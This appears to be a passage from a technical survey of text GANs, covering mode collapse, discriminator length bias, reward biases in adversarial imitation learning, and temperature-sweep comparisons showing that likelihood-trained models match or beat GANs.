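| Length of sequence | Language model | MaskMLE | MaskGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two words | 40.6 | 43.6 | 38.2 |
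| Three words | 75.2 | 77.4 | 70.7 |
| Four words | 91.9 | 92.6 | 88.2 |

Adversarial training raised the share of repeated four-word sequences from 7.4% to 11.8%, although no two complete passages were the same. The paper's main text describes the passages as 10,000 IMDB film reviews of 40 words each, but the table's caption describes them as 1,000 news snippets of 20 words each. Larger samples contain more repeats, so the percentages are hard to compare with those from other papers. The comparison between the three models still holds if all three generated the same amount and kind of text.

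Fedus and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 100 equally likely words. Under the starting language model, MaskGAN's film reviews had a perplexity of 108.3 and MaskMLE's had 273.1. The researchers took this as a sign that MaskGAN was better at continuing its own text without accumulating errors, but keeping to common phrases would also lower perplexity. MaskGAN itself became much worse at predicting real text, reaching a perplexity of 400, which would happen if it had stopped covering part of the data. The researchers suspected that most of this loss occurred towards the ends of passages.

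Human raters nevertheless preferred MaskGAN. They compared pairs of extracts without knowing which system had written them, and gave 300 ratings for each pair of systems. On film reviews, they chose MaskGAN over MaskMLE by 44.3% to 18.3% and over the original language model by 58.0% to 15.7%, with the rest expressing no preference. They preferred real reviews to MaskGAN's by 62.3% to 16.7%. On the news snippets, MaskGAN's lead over MaskMLE was smaller (35.0% to 26.3%), and its lead over SeqGAN (37.0% to 32.0%) could easily be due to chance. The preference for MaskGAN is compatible with its lower variety, because someone comparing two extracts can judge whether each reads well but cannot see that the same phrase appears in dozens of others.

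With badly chosen training settings, the generator repeated itself within a single review. One began "It is a very funny film that is very funny" and then called the film a very funny movie. In another failed run, samples opened with "It is a great movie", "It s a great film" and "It s not the best movie".

### Empty words and single letters

Wong (2017), in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, reported a more complete breakdown. The generator reworded spam emails and was rewarded for making them look legitimate to a spam filter while keeping their meaning. Every run collapsed into "repetitive, low-meaning tokens" within four passes through the training data. This was not a full text GAN, because the filter stayed fixed and could not learn to reject the repeated text. Wong suspected another cause: the rewards gave the generator little indication of how to improve once its text scored badly. Li, Monroe and colleagues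 had met the same problem in dialogue.

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) report the most extreme example in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. Their generator turned random numbers into 32 characters at once, and they trained it on a large collection of sentences without maximum-likelihood pretraining. With the standard GAN objective, it produced a line containing only the letter d, whereas the same network trained with their own objective wrote varied but misspelled lines such as "This year out howneed allowed lo". They noted that the standard objective could do better with more tuning or a more complicated network.

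The discriminator probably did not favour the letter d. At each position, it receives a list of numbers, one for every possible character. In real text, the actual character has the value 1 and all the others have 0. The generator instead supplies probabilities, such as 0.9 for d and small amounts for other letters. Gulrajani and colleagues argue that a standard discriminator learns almost instantly to reject any list that is not made up of exact ones and zeros, whatever the text spells. The generator then receives no useful guidance about which characters to choose, which is another case of reward saturation. Their alternative limits how sharply the discriminator's score can change between similar inputs, so the score has to rise gradually towards real text and can guide the generator.

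That change was not enough for a generator that wrote text one character at a time. *Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training* (Press, Bar and colleagues, 2017) used the same improved objective, and its basic system produced long runs of the letter c, question marks and plus signs. Training on sequences of different lengths still produced a long run of the letter n. Starting with single characters and slowly increasing the length did not solve the problem either. With that method alone, 79.9% of the generated words appeared in a held-out set of real text when sequences were five characters long, but only 27.0% at 32 characters.

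The loops disappeared when Press and colleagues combined these two methods. The generator then wrote misspelled lines such as "Price was one of the plaids rom", and 68.1% of its words appeared in the held-out text. That share rose to 87.7% when they also supplied real text for every character except the last, which the generator had to add. That version wrote lines such as "Researchers have played people a". The objective stayed the same throughout, so the character loops look like failures to learn from the reward rather than a strategy, which would have to earn more reward than the alternatives.

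### Why repeated phrases could earn a reward

The reward is a more plausible cause of repeated phrases and similar captions. The discriminator usually judged each text separately, so it could not directly penalise a sentence for resembling the others. In *Adversarial Feature Matching for Text Generation*, which introduced TextGAN, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2017) add that the usual generator objective penalises fake-looking text more heavily than a lack of variety. A generator that often makes mistakes with unusual sentences can therefore do better by repeating a plausible one.

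Common fragments also look realistic when a discriminator or a metric examines only a few words at a time. The MaskGAN run with all the "great" films improved dramatically on a measure of how many of its four-word sequences also occurred in real reviews. Fedus and colleagues cited this run as an example of how such measures can mislead. The generator was not trained to maximize this measure, but the improvement shows how well stock phrases can match real text over short stretches.

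Some discriminators also discard information about how often a phrase occurs. TextGAN's discriminator slides a set of pattern detectors along the sentence and keeps only the strongest response from each. A detector for "very funny" would therefore give the same result whether the phrase appeared once or three times. Other detectors could still respond to the odd wording where two copies meet, so the discriminator can detect repetition, but only indirectly. This loss of information cannot explain MaskGAN's "very funny" review, because MaskGAN's discriminator uses a recurrent network that reads the words in order.

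MaskGAN had a different problem at first. Suppose the generator fills a gap and produces "the director director guided the series". One "director" must be wrong, but a discriminator given only the completed sentence cannot determine which, because the original could have been "the associate director guided the series" or "the director expertly guided the series". In practice, the discriminator gave both words the same probability, so it did not properly penalize the generator for the added word.

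If the discriminator gave the added word a 0.5 probability of being original, for example, the word would receive a reward of −0.69. If it could identify the original word and gave the added one a probability of only 0.02, the reward would be −3.9. Fedus and colleagues made this possible by also giving the discriminator the passage with its gaps. The problem arose because the discriminator scored each word separately. One that scored the whole sentence could reject it without identifying which "director" was added.

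### Moving from one common phrase to another

A discriminator that keeps training should eventually learn to reject an overused phrase. But the policy gradient can only reinforce text that the generator samples, which after pretraining is most often common phrases. When the discriminator starts rejecting one phrase, the generator is therefore most likely to switch to another common one.

Fedus and colleagues saw something like this in some of their failed runs, where the generator moved between common patterns in the text. Metz and colleagues had seen the same kind of movement between clusters in their toy data. However, Fedus and colleagues said only that the discriminator "may" recognise the repetition, and they published no scores from before and after a change of pattern. The discriminator's part in the movement is therefore a reasonable inference rather than an observation.

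Retraining the discriminator also did not restore the variety of the captions in *Texygen*. *Texygen* updated the discriminator 15 times for each generator update, yet all the adversarial systems produced less varied captions than maximum likelihood did. One possible reason is that mild overuse is hard to detect from separate captions. If a generator writes a certain kind of beach caption twice as often as people do, the ideal discriminator score for that kind of caption is 1/3 instead of 1/2. To learn this small difference, the discriminator has to estimate how common that kind of caption is, even though each example looks normal.

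### Adding a reward for variety

If repetition pays because nothing rewards variety, adding such a reward should reduce it. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that did this. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from examples of good behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain them. Here the examples are human sentences. The system learns a reward for each word and adds these to get a total R(x) for the sentence. It alternates between two steps:

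1. It adjusts the reward to give higher totals to human sentences and lower totals to generated ones.
2. It trains the generator to maximise its expected reward plus its entropy, or spread.

For a fixed reward, the best generator under an objective with the entropy term gives each sentence a probability proportional to exp(R(x)). If only two captions are possible, with rewards of 2.0 and 1.9, it writes the first about 52% of the time and the second about 48%. Without the entropy term, it would write only the first.

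Shi and colleagues tested the system on COCO captions with two versions of BLEU, both computed on sequences of up to five words. The forward version compares generated captions with human ones. The backward version compares human captions with generated ones, so it falls when the generator misses patterns that people use. In a separate test, 20 people judged whether each of 20 captions from each source was real.

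| Source of captions | Forward BLEU | Backward BLEU | Judged to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.434 | 0.508 | 20.5% |
| SeqGAN | 0.439 | 0.469 | 45.0% |
| LeakGAN | 0.632 | 0.506 | 54.3% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.542 | 0.609 | 55.0% |
| Human captions | 0.557 | 0.601 | 72.5% |

The new system matched the human captions on backward BLEU, and the judges rated it slightly higher than LeakGAN. LeakGAN's forward score was higher than that of real captions. Shi and colleagues also attributed this to mode collapse, because LeakGAN kept to safe patterns and missed many others.

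Backward BLEU also depends on sentence quality, because garbled captions share few word sequences with human ones, however much they differ from each other. This may explain why LeakGAN scored about the same as maximum likelihood here, despite its much lower variety in *Texygen*. Some of the new system's gain may therefore have come from better sentences.

The experiment also changed two things at once. Shi and colleagues added an entropy term and rewarded every word, while SeqGAN's discriminator scored only complete sentences. They did not test a version without the entropy term, and they said only that the extra variety "may" come from it. The results are consistent with the claim that a missing reward for variety caused the repetition, but they do not isolate that cause.

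TextGAN provides some evidence that comparing many samples is not enough to prevent repetition. If its generator wrote the same sentence throughout a batch, the identical features would not match the spread of features in real text. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to reduce mode collapse, yet TextGAN was the second least varied system in *Texygen*. They had warned that a small batch may not represent the full distribution. Zhu and colleagues also used their own implementation of TextGAN, so the failure may not lie in the method itself.

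Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sub-sequence for Text Generation*, took the opposite approach, adding more frequent feedback but no reward for variety. Their discriminator scored the opening part of each sentence as well as the whole sentence. They then measured the average negative log-probability each generator assigned to real text, where a lower figure means better coverage. On COCO captions, maximum likelihood scored 0.718, SeqGAN 1.082 and SeqGAN with the extra feedback 0.836, so the feedback recovered about two-thirds of the coverage that SeqGAN had lost. On news sentences, the scores were 2.382, 2.773 and 2.547, a recovery of more than half.

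Chen and colleagues took the scores for the unmodified systems from earlier publications instead of rerunning them, so differences in set-up may account for some of the improvement. Even so, the results suggest that sparse feedback caused part of the loss. Researchers continued to work on both problems in later systems. *A survey on text generation using generative adversarial networks* (2022) describes one called SAL. Its discriminator compares texts instead of classifying them as real or generated, and the generator is rewarded for improving on its earlier output.

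## Whether discriminators favoured short sentences, 2017–2020

A generator can also avoid mistakes by stopping early. Suppose each token it writes has a 5% chance of being a visible error, and the errors are independent. Then 77% of its 5-token sentences are free of errors, compared with 36% of its 20-token sentences and 13% of its 40-token ones. If the discriminator rejects every sentence with an error, a generator that controls when it stops can pass more often by writing shorter sentences. Exposure bias should make the difference larger, because it makes errors more frequent as the sentence goes on.

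Longer text makes detection easier. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) trained detectors on academic text cut to different lengths and measured their AUC. This is the probability that a detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5. A detector built on the language model RoBERTa scored 0.874 with 25 characters, 0.969 with 100 and 0.999 with 200, though it dipped to 0.926 with 125. Two other detectors also rose from about 0.85 to above 0.99. Two hundred characters is roughly 35 English words, so almost all of the gain came within the length of one long sentence.

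*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) analyses detectors that average a score over all the tokens in a text. It finds that the length they need grows with the inverse square of the average difference per token between generated and human text. A generator that halves this difference can therefore write four times as much before it is detected.

### Length as evidence in itself

A discriminator can also use length directly. If a generator writes far more five-word sentences than people do, shortness becomes a sign of machine text. Let n be the number of tokens in a text y. Since every text has exactly one length, p(y) = p(n) · p(y|n), and the same holds for q. The log-odds of an ideal discriminator then split into two terms:

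log(p(y)/q(y)) = log(p(n)/q(n)) + log(p(y|n)/q(y|n))

The first term compares how often people and the generator write texts of that length. It is negative for any length the generator overuses, whether short or long. The second term compares the text only with others of the same length, and it reflects errors in the text. Its average over the generator's texts of a given length is never positive, because that average is the negative of a KL divergence. This average usually falls as texts get longer, since each token adds its own discrepancy.

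Suppose people write 5-token and 20-token sentences equally often, and so does the generator, but 5% of the generator's tokens are errors that people never make. An ideal discriminator gives every sentence with an error a score of zero. It gives an error-free 20-token sentence 0.74 and an error-free 5-token sentence only 0.56, because a long flawless sentence is stronger evidence of a human writer. But the generator is less likely to complete a long sentence without an error, so its average reward is 0.26 for a long attempt and 0.44 for a short one.

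The generator therefore increases its reward by writing more short sentences, until the first term cancels the advantage. If a new ideal discriminator replaces the old one after every small change to the generator, the rewards for short and long sentences become equal when 87% of the generator's sentences are short. If the long sentences have 40 tokens instead of 20, their reward stays lower, and the generator does best by writing only short ones. As with safe phrases, this result depends on using D itself as the reward. If the reward is the density ratio, its average for each length is exactly p(n)/q(n), and the generator gains nothing by departing from human lengths, however many errors it makes.

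Detectors built for other purposes confirm that classifiers use length as a cue, whether generated texts are too short or too long. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh text, brevity was a sign of machine writing, and a detector wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human excerpts. Retraining it on texts more closely matched in length cut this to 13.2%. In *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), ChatGPT's answers were longer than human answers to the same prompts, so detectors trained without controlling for length tended to mistake long human texts for generated ones.

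### The Smart Reply discriminator

Kannan and Vinyals examined how a discriminator treats the length of email replies. Their generator was a model like the one behind Smart Reply, a feature of Google's Inbox app that suggested answers to messages. They trained it by maximum likelihood on pairs of emails and replies, like the app's version, and then left it unchanged. The discriminator, a second recurrent network, read an email with a reply and estimated whether a person had written the reply. In half of its training examples, the reply was a sample from the generator instead of the real one.

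The discriminator was right 62.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A difference in length could account for the entire 12.5-point gap. If 62.5% of the generator's replies and 37.5% of the human replies were short, a classifier that used only length would reach the same accuracy.

To find out what the discriminator had learned, Kannan and Vinyals generated 100 replies to each of 100 donated emails. They ranked the replies separately by the discriminator's score and by the generator's probability. The discriminator's scores rose strongly with length, and long replies scored well even when incoherent.

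The length identity explains the direction of this preference. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2021) note in *On the Use of Linguistic Features* that researchers had long observed that generated replies tend to be shorter than human ones. When they are, p(n)/q(n) is below 1 for short replies and above 1 for long ones, so even an ideal discriminator would score long replies somewhat higher for their length. But the second term would lower its score for an incoherent reply. This discriminator relied too heavily on length, so its high scores for long nonsense were errors.

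Among replies of the same length, the generator's and discriminator's rankings were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.02 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). For an email asking "Are you going to Matt's party on Sunday?", the generator's top one-word replies were "Yes", "No" and "yes", while the discriminator's were "Ya", "Maybe" and "Yeah". "Thank you" was consistently missing from the discriminator's top replies because it was both short and overused, so both terms of the identity counted against it.

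Kannan and Vinyals never trained the generator on these scores. If they had done so with a frozen discriminator, the generator's best strategy would probably have been to write longer, less coherent replies rather than truncated ones. A retrained discriminator would have scored long replies lower once the generator wrote too many of them. The researchers were interested in the scores as a way to evaluate dialogue systems, but cautioned that they had no evidence that a system that fools the discriminator would do better with human judges.

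### Rewards that pay for stopping or for going on

In these examples the discriminator gives one score to the finished text. Some systems instead add up a reward for every token, so length affects the total even if the discriminator's scores don't depend on it. Researchers studied this problem in adversarial imitation learning, where a program called an agent learns to imitate an expert at a task such as controlling a simulated robot. The discriminator compares the agent's individual actions with the expert's. The agent is trained to maximise the sum of its rewards over an episode, and it receives no reward after the episode ends.

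Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that two common rewards computed from the discriminator's output D bias episode length in opposite directions. The reward −log(1 − D) is positive at every step, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode, while log D is negative at every step, so the agent gains by ending it. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these effects survival bias and termination bias. They recommend a third reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when it is below.

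The table applies these rewards to two sentences in which every token has D = 0.4, so the sentences are equally good by the discriminator's scores.

| Reward | 5 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| log D, summed over tokens | −4.6 | −18.3 |
| −log(1 − D), summed over tokens | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| log D − log(1 − D), summed over tokens | −2.0 | −8.1 |
| log D, once at the end | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| −log(1 − D), once at the end | 0.5 | 0.5 |

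Summing log D strongly favours the short sentence, while summing −log(1 − D) strongly favours the long one. In both cases the long sentence's total is four times the short one's because it has four times as many tokens. A single reward at the end removes this effect, although longer sentences may still receive a lower D because they contain more errors.

These biases can produce behaviour on their own. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot with a discriminator that returned 0.5 for every action and so carried no information about the expert. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, the robot still reached about a third of the expert's performance, because episodes ended when it fell and staying upright longer earned more reward. The same reward function failed completely when a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 expert demonstrations.

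They also worked through a small example showing why. The expert moves from a first position to a second and then to the goal. The agent can instead go back from the second position to the first and start again. The backward move earns nothing because the expert never makes it, but the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. With their values for a fully trained discriminator and a slight discount on later rewards, the detour earns 2.44 and the direct route earns 1.78.

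Jena and colleagues tested the rewards in five simple grid worlds. With −log(1 − D), agents succeeded in at most 3% of episodes, and episodes always ran to the time limit. With log D, they succeeded every time in the two worlds where reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode. They succeeded in 83% to 93% of episodes in the other three worlds, where they could also end an episode by failing.

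One of those three environments had four doors. Opening any door ended the episode, but only opening the red one counted as success. When Jena and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant 0.5 and kept the negative reward, the agent succeeded 38% of the time. It had learned to go to the nearest door, which would be the red one in about a quarter of cases.

The combined reward did best in these worlds, with success rates of 91% or more, but it is not neutral in general. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's actions, so D is usually below 0.5 and the combined reward is mostly negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents then often learned to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

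*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) found a similar pattern in six control tasks. The always-positive reward −log(1 − D) worked in all six, while log D and the combined reward each worked well in only two, HalfCheetah (a simulated running animal) and Reacher (a simulated arm). Episodes in those two tasks last a fixed number of steps, so an agent cannot avoid negative rewards by ending early. In the other four, falling over ends the episode.

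To solve this problem, Kostrikov and colleagues proposed that the discriminator also score the state after an episode ends. Stopping then has a learned value instead of an automatic zero, which is high or low depending on whether the expert's episodes also end there. Jena and colleagues found that their own version of this method did not reliably distinguish successful endings from failed ones. In the world with four doors, it succeeded only 26% of the time.

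### From robots to sentences

A text generator's episode ends when it draws the end-of-sentence token. The discriminator can penalise a badly placed ending by giving that token a low score, but when the reward is a sum of log D over tokens, the penalty applies only once. If a sentence breaks off after "the soup was", the end-of-sentence token might get D = 0.01, which lowers the total by 4.6. Five more tokens at D = 0.4 would lower it by about the same amount. If a proper ending is more than five such tokens away, the generator gets a higher total by breaking off, even though the discriminator is almost certain that the ending is wrong.

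MaskGAN, the best-known text GAN with an always-negative reward for each token (log D), could not reduce its total penalty by writing shorter sentences, because it had to fill a fixed number of blanks and received a penalty for each one. SeqGAN's first version also wrote sentences of a fixed length, and its discriminator gave one score at the end, so its reward could not favour short or long sentences.

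Olabiyi, Khazane and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-turn Dialogue Response Generation in an Adversarial Learning Framework*, trained a dialogue system called hredGAN. When the generator produced a reply for the discriminator during training, it predicted each word from the real words that came before it in the human reply, so the two replies had the same number of words. The generator could choose when to stop only after training, when it wrote replies on its own, so adversarial training could not reward it for stopping early.

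DP-GAN, which rewards unpredictable words, may have favoured long sentences. Its word rewards are always positive, and its combined version adds each word's reward to those of the words after it, then multiplies the sum by the sentence's average reward. If the discriminator gave every word a probability of 0.1, each word's reward and the sentence average would both be 2.3. Ignoring any discount on later words, the first word's total would be 26.5 in a 5-word sentence and 106 in a 20-word one.

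Ending the sentence at any point therefore rules out the further rewards that more words could bring. DP-GAN also uses the same reward totals to weight its training on human text, which would give long human sentences more influence than short ones.

DP-GAN generated nearly three times as much text as its baselines on Yelp. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the novelty reward, which they say gives low scores to short, repeated text and high scores to novel, longer text. They correctly note that a long sentence does not automatically score well, because the sentence reward is an average. But the generator learns from the sum of the rewards, so when they are positive, longer text can earn a higher total. This survival bias is a plausible second cause of the extra length, though Xu and colleagues did not propose or test it. One dialogue result counts against it, because the version with only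 word rewards generated slightly less text than the likelihood-trained generator, even though its rewards were also positive. Comparing summed and averaged word rewards in otherwise identical systems would separate the two explanations.

### Measured lengths

For dialogue, reviews and news sentences, the evidence that generators could benefit from truncating their text is stronger than the evidence that they did truncate it. Xu and colleagues, Olabiyi and colleagues, and *DialogWAE* (Gu, Cho and colleagues, 2018) reported the length of replies from systems with and without adversarial training. *DialogWAE* compared HRED, a dialogue model trained by maximum likelihood, with a dialogue version of SeqGAN. The table shows how much longer or shorter the adversarial system's text was in each case.

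| Source | Text | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (SeqGAN) | Yelp reviews | −7% |
| Xu and colleagues (SeqGAN) | Amazon reviews | +23% |
| Xu and colleagues (SeqGAN) | Film dialogue | +3% |
| Olabiyi and colleagues | Film dialogue | −11% |
| Olabiyi and colleagues | Ubuntu technical support | +19% |
| Gu and colleagues | Telephone conversations | +42% |
| Gu and colleagues | Everyday dialogue | +50% |

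Text became longer in five of the seven comparisons. The three from Xu and colleagues are the most informative, because the same type of generator was first trained with maximum likelihood and could end its sentences at any point up to 40 words. Length did not change in a consistent direction across these three.

Gu and colleagues report the largest differences. Replies from the dialogue SeqGAN averaged 17.2 words against HRED's 12.1 in telephone conversations, and 15.1 against 10.1 in everyday dialogue. But the two were separate models, so the discriminator may not be the reason. SeqGAN's replies also contained more repetition. The share of distinct words within a reply was 0.71 against HRED's 0.81 in the telephone conversations, and 0.75 against 0.94 in the everyday dialogue. Some of this is expected, because a longer reply has more room for repeated words.

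The figures from Olabiyi and colleagues in the table compare an early version of hredGAN, with no random noise in the generator, to the same network trained without a discriminator. The researchers concluded that the discriminator hardly affected this version because the discriminator's task was too easy. The two differences may therefore be little more than variation between training runs.

Their finished system, by contrast, added noise to the generator, produced 64 candidate replies and kept the one the discriminator scored highest. With separate noise for each word, its replies were 1.54 times as long as human ones in the film data and 1.10 times as long in the Ubuntu data. When it produced only one reply instead of 64, the noise did not appreciably improve its results, which suggests that much of the extra length came from the discriminator's selection.

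That discriminator gave higher scores to longer and more informative replies. In one Ubuntu conversation, it gave 0.993 to advice about using the installer and 0.749 to "I'm not sure, I don't know." A reply's score was the geometric mean of its word scores, so adding words did not automatically raise the score. As with Smart Reply, the discriminator had learned this preference from the difference between human and generated text. HRED's replies about films were about half as long as human ones, so length was a useful clue.

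Data preparation also made truncation less likely. Xu and colleagues removed dialogue examples with replies of fewer than five words, as Li, Monroe and colleagues had done. The remaining training data contained no human replies that short, so p(n) in the length identity is zero for them, and an ideal discriminator rejects them all, including ordinary answers such as "Yes, I do."

de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, come closest to recording a generator that shortened its sentences. Their system, ScratchGAN, had no maximum-likelihood pretraining, so it learned its sentence lengths entirely from the discriminator. The generator could end a sentence at any point up to 50 tokens, and the discriminator scored the text after every token. In early experiments, the generator avoided both short and long sentences. This surprised the researchers,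 who had expected a discriminator that reads words in order to notice sentences of unusual length.

They then gave the discriminator explicit information about each token's position, encoded as eight waves with different periods. The generator's sentence lengths moved much closer to those of real news sentences, but were still slightly biased towards shorter ones.

ScratchGAN's reward may have contributed to that bias. The reward for each token was 2D − 1, which is negative whenever D is below 0.5, so while the discriminator was successfully identifying generated text, each extra token was likely to lower the total reward. The effect would have been weak, because in the best settings for the news data each later reward counted for 23% as much as the one before it, and a penalty two tokens ahead had about 5% of its full weight. The researchers did not test this explanation or report the lengths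 that a likelihood-trained model produced on the same data.

Their method of choosing models would also probably have hidden any generator that had learned to write only short sentences. They kept the version of each model whose sentences were closest to real ones on a measure that gets worse when sentences are much shorter or longer than average. When they compared models, they also made sure that all of them matched the sentence lengths in the data.

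## How much of the damage adversarial training caused: comparisons of 2018–2021

Most of the adversarial generators in these early tests wrote less varied text than likelihood-trained models did, but human judges sometimes still preferred it. Changing one sampling parameter in an ordinary likelihood-trained model can produce the same result with much less computation, because it requires no discriminator or further training.

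### Softmax temperature

That number is the softmax temperature, T. A language model first computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned. Lowering T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. For example, a model might continue "the soup was" with one of four words, the last of which makes no sense.

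| Temperature | good | cold | salty | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 29% | 21% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 25% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 11% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

If every word of a 20-word sentence were equally likely to be nonsense, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 would raise the share of sentences with no nonsense words from 36% to 87%. But the probability of "salty", a perfectly good word, would also drop from 15% to 6%. Near T = 0, the model always picks its most likely word and writes the same text every time. A news model in *Language GANs Falling Short* wrote ungrammatical sentences at T = 2, grammatical but rambling ones at T = 1, and good ones at T = 0.7. At T = 0, it repeated a single sentence about a company's share price.

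### Comparing whole curves

Comparing generators at a single temperature is misleading. If adversarial training concentrates a generator's probabilities, its text at T = 1 may look better than a likelihood-trained model's only because it picks unlikely words less often. *Language GANs Falling Short* therefore proposes a temperature sweep, in which each model generates text at a range of temperatures and the results form a curve of quality against variety.

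The researchers built their own text GAN using SeqGAN's method, with optional features from several later systems, and tried 300 combinations of settings on each data set. For the likelihood-trained model, they used the same code with adversarial training switched off and tried 50 combinations per data set.

The researchers first used SeqGAN's synthetic test, where lower scores are better. SeqGAN had scored 8.74 and LeakGAN 7.04. The likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at temperature 1, 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001, where nearly all its outputs were the same sentence. Because this score ignores variety, the researchers also measured how much probability each generator assigned to unseen data. On the two measures together, the likelihood-trained model beat the GANs at every level of variety they compared.

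They then used real news sentences. The table gives scores for sequences of up to five words, and the GAN results come from an earlier survey.

| Source of text | BLEU | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood, T = 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

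At T = 0.8, the likelihood-trained model beat LeakGAN and TextGAN on both measures. The other three GANs were more varied than it was at this temperature but had far lower BLEU. The likelihood-trained model's curve was also better than theirs.

BLEU is a poor guide to quality here. At the temperature where the model's BLEU matched that of real news, many of its sentences made little sense. The researchers had to lower the temperature until BLEU was twice as high to get consistently good sentences. So they repeated the comparison with two other scores. The first came from a language model trained on real news and tested on generated text. The second, called the reverse score, came from a model trained on generated text and tested on real news, so it gets worse when the generated text lacks variety. The likelihood-trained model again did better.

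The GANs' curves never passed the likelihood-trained model's, as they should have somewhere if the discriminator had done more than narrow the generators' output. Much of the apparent gain from fooling the discriminator was therefore no better than what narrowing the output distribution achieves without one. The GANs fell short of the likelihood-trained model's curve, which means that adversarial training either narrowed the output less efficiently than lowering the temperature does or did some other damage as well. The researchers left that question open, but they found that the generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

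The sweep is still used. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) applies it to language models that refine a whole passage over many steps, because low entropy can artificially improve a common quality score.

### Coverage of real text

*Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (Tevet, Habib and colleagues, 2018) measured how well SeqGAN predicted real Wikipedia text, one character at a time. The measure was bits per character, the average of −log₂ of the probability the generator assigned to the actual next character. Guessing evenly among the 27 possible characters gives 4.75 bits, and the best language models of the time scored 1.19.

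SeqGAN's generator needed 1.85 bits per character after maximum-likelihood pretraining and 1.99 after adversarial training, and the figure kept rising as adversarial training continued. The 0.14-bit increase makes a real 100-character passage about 16,000 times less probable under the model.

Narrowing alone could produce such a loss. If people used the four words about soup in the proportions shown for T = 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the average number of bits needed to predict each word from 1.65 to 1.84. The measurements therefore show that SeqGAN covered real text less well, but not that it wrote worse. Tevet and colleagues thought its samples had become slightly worse, though they printed only a few.

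In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018), Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly evaluated both the quality and the diversity of generated text. They tuned each system's settings in up to 100 trials on a collection of 600,000 sentences, then retrained the best version seven times. Human raters scored the samples from 1 to 5 for grammar and clarity, and gave real sentences 4.27.

| Training | Different four-token sequences | Reverse score (lower is better) | Human rating |
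|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 43,500 | 80.3 | 3.37 |
| SeqGAN, one score per sentence | 34,900 | 94.6 | 3.49 |
| SeqGAN, scores from sampled completions | 38,200 | 106.6 | 2.78 |
| SeqGAN, a score after every token | 56,200 | 80.7 | 3.27 |

The version with one score per sentence showed the usual pattern of less variety and slightly better ratings, but its ratings varied by 0.22 between runs, more than its lead over maximum likelihood. The version with a score after every token did not lose variety. Some of its extra sequences were probably mistakes, since a language model trained on real text predicted its output less accurately.

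Semeniuta and colleagues chose settings using a distance between real and generated sentences that reflects both quality and variety. They got the best results with the lowest generator learning rates, which they equated with no adversarial training. The best GANs in *Language GANs Falling Short* also had the smallest learning rates and a lot of pretraining.

Researchers may have added to the loss of variety by how they chose which version of a GAN to keep. In *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*, Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019) stopped training each GAN where its BLEU on validation data was highest, and BLEU does not account for repetition. On photograph captions, RankGAN had a higher BLEU than maximum likelihood (0.376 against 0.334), but its captions were more alike (Self-BLEU of 0.402 against 0.268). RankGAN also scored lower (0.147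 against 0.210) on a measure that compares how often each word sequence occurs in real and generated captions, where 1 is a perfect match.

### A separately trained discriminator

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *The Detection of Distributional Discrepancy for Text Generation*, asked directly whether adversarial training brought generated text closer to real text. They froze the generator at various points and trained a fresh discriminator against it until the discriminator stopped improving. Their main measure was half the total difference between the two distributions:

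d = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Total variation distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no text in common. It equals an ideal discriminator's accuracy minus its error rate, so if that discriminator is right 71% of the time, the distance is 0.42. After pretraining, SeqGAN's generator had a distance of 0.42 on captions and 0.57 on news.

The researchers then updated the generator with feedback from the trained discriminator, using different amounts of generated text and different ranges of scores, and measured the distance from real text again. It rose in 49 of 50 settings and stayed the same in the other. A second measure, the gap between the average scores of real and generated text, gave slightly better results. On news, it fell from 0.47 to as low as 0.44 when the generator learned only from sentences that scored above 0.5. Over many rounds of ordinary adversarial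 training on captions, the distance from real text grew for both SeqGAN and RelGAN, a later text GAN.

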